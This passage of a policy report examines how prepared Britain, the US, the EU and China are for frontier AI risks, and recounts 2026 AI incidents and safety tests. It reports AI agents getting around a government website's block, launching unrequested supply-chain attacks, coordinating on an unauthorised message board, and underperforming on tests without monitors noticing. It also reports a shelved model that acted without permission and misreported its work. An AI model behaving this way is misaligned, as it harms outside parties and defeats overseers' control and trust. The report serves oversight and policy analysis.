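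Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. With three successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. It is much more certain that the model can complete the attack at all. Because the simulated network also had no security team watching it, the result is good evidence that Mythos Preview could take over a small, weakly defended network once inside, but poor evidence about what it could do to a better-defended one, such as a bank's.

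The second test examined how a model behaves when nobody asks it to attack. AISI reported on 28 September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out simulated supply-chain attacks on targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other organisations will install. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol carried out such attacks in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026).

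The Astra result bears more directly on loss of control, because nobody had requested the attack. It also suggests that the newer model was more than four times as likely to attack without being asked. However, the testers used a pre-release version and switched off the OpenAI software that screens for dangerous cyber activity, so the 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Astra would do this for an ordinary customer. It is a better guide to what could happen if the screening failed, or if OpenAI's own staff ran the model without it.

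No British official could have stopped either model's release. Anthropic itself decided to restrict Mythos Preview to selected partners. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, more than three weeks before AISI's results became public. AISI may have warned OpenAI privately before then, but the company was free to decide how to respond. In Washington, the June order gave officials a chance to examine a model but no power to block its release. The AI Office was in the strongest legal position, since it could have pressed OpenAI to restrict Astra in the EU, but it would have needed AISI's findings, or its own, in time to act.

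Test results are still useful to governments that cannot stop a release, because they give some warning of what other models will soon be able to do. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models (models anyone can download), GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a closed model can take over a simulated company network in April, defenders should expect an open-weight model with similar skills by autumn.

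AISI also advises the prime minister directly. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Andy Burnham on 29 November, and the government published the letter the next day. AISI told him that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The letter is strong evidence that Britain's testers can reach their own judgement and get it to the head of government.

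### Outside evaluators inside the companies

An institute that tests a finished model will miss dangers that arise while the developer is still training it or trying it out. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a remedy on 12 September 2026 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committing Anthropic to have evaluators from an independent organisation work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

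An evaluator embedded in an AI company could see a model's behaviour during training, read internal incident reports and question the engineers, and so learn much more than a tester who has a few weeks with a finished model. But evaluators who share an office with the engineers and need the company's permission to stay may become reluctant to criticise it. They would also be of little use to a government if their contracts prevented them from telling officials what they found.

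By early December, there was clearer evidence that the two companies had promised to embed evaluators than that they had done it. The White House Accord requires both companies to hire external auditors, but these are not a substitute for embedded evaluators, because they need not work at the company or watch a model in training. CNA reported the deadlines from the White House meeting of 3 December, and none of them was for embedding evaluators. Better evidence that the companies had kept their promise would be the evaluators' names, their start date, and a written right to publish or to alert a government without the company's approval.

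### Plans for an AI emergency

The 2023 edition of Britain's National Risk Register, the government's public list of the most serious risks to the country, classed AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning one that builds up over years. The register treats floods and terrorist attacks as acute risks, and for these it describes a reasonable worst case for planners to prepare for. The chronic label suits job losses or the slow spread of false information, but not a sudden emergency such as an AI agent breaking into hospital computers.

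In October 2026, three months after the attack on Hugging Face, Narayan said the British government would develop procedures for incidents involving AI agents, including how to contain them and how to support the people affected. The procedures will need to specify who is in charge. Each kind of emergency in Britain normally has a lead department, and ministers coordinate through a crisis committee called COBR. In the hospital case, the health ministry, the science ministry and the National Cyber Security Centre could each reasonably expect to lead. Burnham announced on 30 November that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, which could decide who leads before an emergency happens.

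The condition of the government's computers matters as much as the plan. The National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, found in *Government cyber resilience* (January 2025) that 58 critical government IT systems had significant gaps in their defences. One in three cyber security posts was vacant or filled by temporary staff. Nearly two years later, a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham said AI tools had enabled it. He then ordered a rapid review of every department's cyber defences, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The government had time to carry out such a review between the auditors' warning and the attack.

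In two government pilots, frontier AI helped staff find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities, The Tribune reports. The government's central monitoring service has cut the time it takes to fix a known weakness from 50 days to eight. A bill now before Parliament would require providers of essential services, such as energy and water, to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Ministers have promised only to review whether government services should follow the same rules, so the bill might not cover another attack like the one on the pensions department.

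A 2016 US presidential directive divided responsibility for responding to a major cyberattack. The Justice Department, through the FBI, would pursue the attackers, while the Department of Homeland Security would help victims protect their systems. The directive was written on the assumption that there would be a human attacker to pursue. If a company's own AI agent causes the harm, the urgent task is to get the company to shut it down and account for any copies, a job the directive did not describe.

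The US cyber security agency, CISA, ran its first exercise for an AI security incident in June 2024, with more than 50 specialists from government and industry. In January 2025 it published a guide to sharing information about such incidents. The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 called on CISA to revise the federal playbooks for responding to incidents to cover AI systems. This work deals mainly with attacks on AI systems, and less with AI as a possible source of attacks.

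*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the federal government could detect and respond to three kinds of emergency: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign power stealing a powerful model, and users getting around a model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. Intelligence agencies already deal with theft, and health and security agencies already deal with biological attacks. No agency is as obviously responsible for loss of control, so it probably needs a plan most. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, calls for a shared definition of a loss-of-control incident and clear warning signs. Without these, a company and a government could spend the first hours of an emergency arguing about whether it had begun.

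China's revised national emergency plan lists AI safety risks alongside pandemics and cyberattacks, as Tse (2025) points out in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* This puts AI under an existing chain of command, but the listing is weak evidence that anyone has rehearsed the response. In 2025, the EU adopted a plan for how its institutions and member states should work together during large cyberattacks. In an AI emergency, the EU's AI Office could press the developer to withdraw a model, while national governments would have to restore disrupted services such as hospitals.

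### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal AI policy. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer who led the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and has no background in technology, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Trump told the Force to keep the United States ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. Clayton considers staying ahead part of protecting those interests, because he thinks falling behind would increase the risks from the country's adversaries.

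His three vice chairs are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The leaders all have other demanding jobs, so the force's work will depend heavily on the staff their agencies lend them. Clayton and national cyber director Sean Cairncross run a working group on the White House Accord, and Michael is building a system for companies to warn the government of incidents.

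The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, which ends on 12 February 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). At the same meeting, the Force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cyber security, biosecurity and the control of models. Members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account. However, under the charter, they must consider whether companies should be legally required to report breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards.

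Clayton has already dealt with one incident. After Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests, officials told the company to help those affected and prevent a repeat, he said in an interview reported in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he added. It helps companies to know which official will call them, but the Force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. If a company ignored Clayton, he would have to turn to an agency with legal powers, such as Ferguson's, which can demand documents.

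The Justice Department could also help. On 5 November it announced its own task force to coordinate investigations and lawsuits involving AI, and to serve as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes the task force's focus as misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. That focus is less suited to cases where a company's AI agent causes harm by accident.

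On 3 December, members of the Force met the Accord's signatories and repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The government had formed a technical judgement on a new risk and told the public, as a prepared government should. But the published summary of the meeting left out the evidence, so outside experts could not check the conclusion.

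Representative Lori Trahan, co-author of the FRONTIER Act, objects that the Force has no lasting strategy backed by legislation. Her objection is strongest on incident reporting, because a future president could abolish Michael's reporting system in a day and companies can already choose what to report. But a system that starts work within months may be more useful in 2027 than a statute that Congress is still debating.

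### How ready are the four governments?

Published rankings of government readiness for AI mostly don't measure whether a government can test models or respond to an emergency. The research firm Oxford Insights placed the United States first of 188 countries in its *Government AI Readiness Index 2024*, which measures whether a government can use AI in public services. A strong technology industry and good data raise a country's score. The International Monetary Fund's *AI Preparedness Index* covers 174 economies and measures factors such as digital infrastructure and workers' skills. A country could score near the top of both indexes without having a government body to contact if an AI agent escaped from a company's test.

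China and the EU have the strongest legal means of learning about serious incidents. Since November 2025, Chinese operators of critical infrastructure have had to report major cyber incidents within an hour. EU law requires developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents, though this may not cover accidents during testing. The US government relies on voluntary reports to the new Force, though California has its own reporting requirement. Britain relies on AISI's relationships with the companies, and the dispute over early access showed that the British government has little control over those companies.

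On the public evidence, Britain is the best of the four at evaluating models. AISI has the staff, publishes numbers that others can examine, and told the prime minister plainly what it did not know. CAISI may know more than it publishes, since it works with the US intelligence agencies, but its $10 million a year is very little for the country where most of the leading developers are based. The EU's AI Office has not yet shown that it can test a frontier model to AISI's standard. Chinese laboratories have relevant skills, but outsiders know little about what officials do with the laboratories' findings.

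Britain and the United States are weakest at responding to emergencies. Britain is still writing its procedures for AI agents, and the US Force is still deciding what to recommend. The EU and China have more power to make a company withdraw a model, but withdrawal would help only if the company still controlled every copy. Governments may have classified plans that are better than their public ones.

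## What did the AI incidents of 2026 show about governments' response?

In 2026, AI agents from several companies entered computer systems without permission, mostly while their developers were training or testing them. Governments usually acted within days or weeks of hearing about an incident, but they often heard late. Companies took months to discover some incidents, and OpenAI then waited another month before telling Australia about one. The table lists the main cases. The fourth column relies on the first public disclosure where no earlier notice to a government is known.

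| Incident | When it happened | Who brought it to light | When a government knew | What officials did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | OpenAI | 10 September | Closed the portal, held a review, promised a law |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, the victim | 16 July at the latest | Published advice, questioned OpenAI, opened a Senate inquiry |
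| Anthropic models in three organisations' systems | From April | Anthropic | 30 July at the latest | EU questions to Anthropic |
| Anthropic model's false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Anthropic | Late September at the earliest | Unclear |
| Google's Gemini in three companies' systems | May | Google | October at the latest | Unclear |
| OpenAI agents probing US government websites | Summer | OpenAI | Late September at the latest | Unclear |
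| Unsanctioned agent behaviour in tests by Britain's AISI | Reported 4 August | AISI | AISI is itself a government body | Published an incident report |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 AI incidents between July and October, about half of which affected an outside party, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* The executive at the security company Mitiga who wrote the article believes the real number is over 80. That figure is a personal tally, and the article does not list the cases, so 30 is the safer number.

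### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of an internal test. It tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned to a Services Australia website where researchers look up statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. When the agency's site refused some requests, the agent got around the block and opened non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

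The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later described the effect on privacy as minor.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of test and training runs. The company then took another 29 days to tell Australia. It attributed this second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported. Its email arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. (It was still 18 June in the United States when the agent got in, so some accounts count 84 days.)

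The email went to an address where Services Australia collects security tips from the public. Staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. On 15 September they confirmed the weakness, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) at 5.26 pm, and took the website offline at 6 pm. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September. Albanese told the public on 24 September, while in New York for the UN General Assembly.

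OpenAI was therefore responsible for most of the delay. The company knew for 29 days about a weakness in a government server that anyone else could have found and used, while the agency closed the website less than six days after the email arrived. But Services Australia had also failed to notice the breach for 83 days. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without the email.

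Information also spread slowly within the government, partly because Services Australia rated the incident as "low" in impact. That rating fairly reflected the harm to patients, but not the fact that an AI agent had broken into a government system without anyone asking it to. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources had planned to handle major AI incidents through existing crisis arrangements, as it explains in *Keep Australians safe*, but a low rating gave officials little reason to use them. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which opened in early 2026, heard nothing for nine days. Services Australia had not contacted it when a minister's aide suggested doing so, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

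Officials' first public account was also too reassuring. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent's contact with three other government websites appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. One of those sites belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and the agent had tried and failed to reach non-public data there. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that Marles had met OpenAI's Sam Altman about a week before the email arrived. By then OpenAI's security team had known of the breach for about three weeks, though Altman may not have known.

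The government had good advice about this kind of weakness. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory* had told agencies that frontier AI makes old systems and poor security more dangerous, and the Medicare website was an old system. Australia's national auditor had found Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to CyberMaterial. Days after the breach, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months, as Satter (2026) reported. The five governments did not yet know that an agent had entered an Australian government website.

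### Australia's inquiries

A parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Kwon admitted that the company should have told those affected much sooner. He said it had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had since learned that it is better to warn people with partial information. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

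The government had meanwhile ordered a rapid review by its own agencies. On 10 November, 47 days after Albanese's announcement, it published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. Albanese told reporters that they included mandatory reporting by AI companies, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. But the recommendation is only to "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The review also suggests legal protection for companies that promptly disclose incidents and near misses, which would make them less afraid that their own reports will be used as evidence against them.

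The review also proposed considering a new offence for companies whose models cause harm that the companies failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. Albanese promised a bill in 2027 and a regulator with the power to impose large penalties. He did not answer directly when asked whether the June breach would have been illegal under the new law. The Australian Federal Police opened no investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

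The government published the recommendations without the findings. When Albanese first announced the breach, he said investigators would examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The public still does not know why they failed, and neither do foreign governments that may have the same weakness.

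### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face noticed that it was under attack much sooner. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and on 16 July the company announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken in, though it did not know which model was responsible. The agents left a large trail, and Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its records, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A single agent on a statistics website is harder to spot, so Services Australia's failure was less glaring than the comparison suggests.

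OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and said so publicly the next day. Its technical report of 26 August identified the main model as a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release. The company had missed earlier warnings. One of its teams saw models reaching the open internet from their test environment in late May, and an alert in June did not stop the test, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. If companies had been required to report near misses, a regulator could have learned of these warnings weeks before the attack.

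Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's invitation, working on its premises for a total of six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

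OpenAI decided which events the researchers could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period they could examine as 7 to 13 July, while the researchers' own report lists 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes late May, when OpenAI missed its first warning. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI deserves credit for admitting outsiders, but an investigator with legal powers could have chosen which dates to examine.

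US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September, according to *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (Axios, September 2026). On 30 September, an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was also investigating the industry (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*). Axios reported that the FTC inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so it is not evidence of a quick reaction. By early December, two subcommittees of the House of Representatives had also heard evidence on cyber incidents involving AI, including Leiserson's testimony, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (2026).

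### Disclosures by other companies

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. The earliest test took place in April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), so the longest delay before disclosure was about three months. The models had been told they were in an offline simulation, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that helped run the tests. This makes the models' mistake easier to understand than that of the Medicare agent, which got around an explicit refusal.

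Anthropic took 72 days to detect that one of its models had sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. The police had the tip from the first day, but a message doesn't help officials who cannot tell that an AI model made it up. Anthropic's agents also submitted the incomplete US visa applications that Jay Clayton of the Super Intelligence Force dealt with.

TechRadar reports that Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Meta has also disclosed unauthorised actions by its agents, but the article gives no dates for them, so it is unclear how long Meta took to disclose them.

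OpenAI's agents also probed US government websites during the summer. The company disclosed this in late September and paused training of its latest models hours later, according to the Associated Press (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, September 2026). The public learned of the US and Australian cases in the same week, even though OpenAI is based in the United States, which has far larger intelligence agencies than Australia.

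### Where officials moved quickly

On 24 July, three days after OpenAI identified its agents as the source, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published advice for Australian organisations about the Hugging Face attack. The advice explained that OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards for the test and that the models' behaviour did not reflect normal use. However, the directorate did not yet know about the Medicare breach in Australia, which had happened 35 days earlier, and would not hear of it for another 53 days.

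The EU's AI Office sent its first safety questions to AI companies 22 days after gaining its enforcement powers, and followed up with OpenAI and Anthropic in November. That was a prompt start for a regulator using new powers, though the office had not announced a formal investigation of either company by then.

AISI's report on its own tests, which the advisory firm Sibenco dates to 4 August, is a different kind of good response. Public Digital's *What the AISI incident teaches us about modern cyber resilience* (2026) praises the report's depth and clarity. A government is more persuasive in asking companies to admit their mistakes if its own testers admit theirs. The incident also shows that moving tests from companies to government laboratories does not by itself make the tests safe.

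In October, NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency published guidance on incidents involving AI agents. Its ten practices range from preparation to reporting, and all are voluntary, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026). The guidance took about three months, far less time than a law would have. An executive at Mitiga objects that it is written mainly for organisations that train or test agents, although Hugging Face and Services Australia were doing neither when agents reached their systems. However, one of the practices is for developers to notify the organisations affected.

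All these responses relied on powers and staff the governments already had. When officials needed a new power, such as Australia's planned penalties, they had to wait for a legislature to approve it.

### Which duties to report would have helped?

OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that reporting such incidents to the government was voluntary, and both said they would welcome a legal duty to do so. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company would already notify Australian authorities within days of detecting an incident.

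The EU and California had reporting duties in force at the time, but neither clearly covered these cases. The Next Web points out that the EU's rules may not apply to the internal model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. California's SB 53, as signed, applies mainly to incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophic risk. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its own developer, which might include agents' use of a secret message board. The law probably wouldn't cover a break-in at a statistics website.

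If a reporting duty had covered the Medicare breach, though, and the time limit had run from 12 August, when OpenAI documented it, California's 15-day limit would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before the email to Services Australia. New York's 72-hour limit, which is not yet in force, would have required one by 15 August. But those reports would have gone to officials in California or New York, and someone would still have had to tell the Australian government.

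Even an immediate report on 12 August would have removed only 29 of the 83 days. The other 54 passed before OpenAI had documented the breach, and a company cannot report an incident it has not found. A reporting deadline would also not have shortened the 72 days Anthropic took to detect the false police tip. To get earlier warnings, governments would also need to watch their own systems more closely and require companies to monitor their agents. One obligation Australia is considering would require companies to maintain security controls at every stage of development, which could include such monitoring.

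Where reports go also matters. Services Australia lost a day and a half because OpenAI wrote to a public inbox, then took four more days to confirm the weakness. A law could name one office that must receive reports at any hour and pass them to the affected agency, the signals directorate and the AI Safety Institute at the same time.

### What the known incidents leave out

An incident becomes public only if somebody finds it and discloses it. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, far more than appear in the table. In the week before the Sydney hearing, the company said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on its search for such incidents, which covers about 50 petabytes of data. A company that searched less thoroughly would find fewer incidents and could look safer than OpenAI. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had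 looked for unauthorised contact with Australian government systems and found none, which is reassuring only to the extent that its search was thorough.

The known delays are also likely to be shorter than the true average. If an agent entered a system in October 2026 and its developer needs 100 days to notice, the incident cannot appear in any list before January 2027. The recent cases already public are the ones that somebody found quickly, so a run of short delays in the autumn would not show that companies or governments had become better at detecting incidents.

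All four companies in TechRadar's count are American. This could be because Chinese developers had fewer incidents, looked less hard for them, or reported them only to their own government, but the count doesn't show which.

The Medicare case also put little pressure on the government. Services Australia could take five days to confirm a weakness in a statistics website without patients coming to harm, and the agent had finished its work months before. The case is therefore poor evidence of how well officials would contain an active agent or keep a hospital running during an attack.

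Some incidents may never be discovered, because the evidence does not last. Organisations typically keep system logs for 90 days, according to TechRadar. OpenAI's email reached Services Australia 83 days after the breach, so under a 90-day limit the agency would have had a week to find the relevant records. If the delay were four months, like Google's, a victim with the same limit would have no logs from the day of the breach and would have to rely on the company's account.

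## Do leaders, legislators and the public know what the AI companies know?

Leaders, legislators and the public mostly do not know what the AI companies know, although some officials know much more than others. A few US security agencies can test the most capable models before release. Members of Congress, most other governments and the public usually have to wait until a company publishes information or a journalist uncovers it. Polls suggest that the public worries about AI more than experts do, but a forecasting survey suggests that the public also expects slower progress than experts do.

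### How companies come to know more

Developers use their models internally before they sell them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes growing evidence that this period is sometimes long, and argues that developers may eventually keep their best models entirely to themselves. Research is probably the most valuable internal use, because a model that helps build its successor gives the company a lead over competitors.

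Regulators of other dangerous products see more before release. A US drug company must send its trial plans and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out, so officials are watching when the risks are least understood. AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to reveal about unreleased models. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice call for some confidential reports on internal use, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) finds that developers have little guidance on what to put in them. It proposes that the reports cover what the model can do, how staff use it, what safeguards apply and who is responsible.

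The company also designs most of the safety tests, runs them and chooses which results to publish. Its main publication is a system card, a safety report that accompanies a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is long and includes some unflattering findings, such as that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI revised the card on three days in the four weeks after launch. On 9 September, six days after publication, it expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its operators intend. OpenAI now warned that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable. An official who read only the launch-day version would have been more confident than OpenAI was a week later.

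Outside testers can get different results from the company's. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch, describes very hard hacking tasks in which models could cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But in AISI's tests, Astra carried out simulated supply-chain attacks more than four times as often as Sol. Astra sometimes attacked even after the testers had told it that anything not listed was off limits, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

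Neither set of tests used OpenAI's normal safeguards, so the safeguards do not explain why the results differ. OpenAI's own test imitated the failure at Hugging Face. The company may have trained Astra to avoid failures like that one without the training carrying over to a different kind of attack. For 25 days after the launch, the public had only OpenAI's reassuring result.

The companies' own knowledge has limits too. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without its monitors detecting it, at least when researchers told it to try. The company also took 54 days to document its agent's break-in at the Medicare website. Even if a law required a company to share everything it knew, governments would still not learn what the company had missed.

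### What officials learn before a launch

The US government gained better access to new AI models in 2026, though only for some officials. Under the voluntary scheme that President Trump ordered on 2 June, officials can have up to 30 days with a model before its wider release, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to qualify, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

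In late June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). Sam Altman told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal (2026), *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. That sounds much like licensing, although the president's executive order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). The administration also reviewed GPT-6 Astra before its launch.

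The new arrangement does less for legislators. The measurements used to decide which models qualify are classified, and the White House has not published the framework for the reviews, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. A member of Congress who wants to know whether a review found anything alarming would have to ask the agencies or the company. Foreign governments may have to wait longer, because the US government wants to test new American models first. A senior US official described this as the policy for every new frontier model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A British minister would then learn of a danger only after the US government had, and AISI might not learn of it before release.

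### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the release after internal tests, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some ways but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what work it had done (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

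In the tests, the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* gives a possible reason. OpenAI had been trying to fix "model laziness", in which a model gives up when a task becomes difficult. An agent that keeps trying after a first failure is more useful to a customer, but it is more likely to look for a way around a refusal.

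Among government officials, those in the US had the best chance of knowing any of this before the news broke on 28 September. The period for government access would have opened 30 days before launch, so for an October launch it would have opened by 28 September unless OpenAI had planned to launch in the last three days of the month. But participation was voluntary, and it is unclear whether OpenAI had handed over the model.

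AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release and had seen it exceed its instructions, so AISI had reason to suspect that a related model had the same fault. It may not have been able to check, because Washington had asked companies to hold new models back. The EU requires developers to notify it of the riskiest models during development, but officials cannot tell from such a notification which tests a model has failed.

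California could have received the information under SB 53, which requires the largest developers to send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. If OpenAI had discovered the problem just after sending one summary, the next could have arrived almost three months later. The company might also have left the problem out, since a tendency to misreport finished work is not obviously a catastrophic risk.

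Legislators and the public learned of the problem from the Journal and OpenAI, and they still know little about it. Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the Journal did not name the tests, according to Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*. Companies also usually publish a system card when they launch a model, and a cancelled launch removes that occasion. A responsible company is more likely to cancel a launch when the fault is more serious, so rules that depend on a release can leave the public with the least detail about the worst models.

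OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation became public. In the system card, which the blogger Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI acknowledged that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. That resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1. The new model may have been much better than the shelved one on this point, but outsiders would need both models' test scores to know. The card also cites an evaluation by AISI, which suggests the British testers had regained some access to OpenAI's models by then.

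### What the industry has told governments

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). More than 1,200 people had signed within a day. The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026).

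The letter's signatories worry that AI systems may soon do most of the work of building better AI systems. If so, progress could speed up "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" (quoted in 6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Governments can't use that option today because they can't reliably check how fast a company, let alone a foreign one, is developing its models.

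Amodei went further in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to create more capable ones, "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed embedded evaluators, industry-wide coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier.

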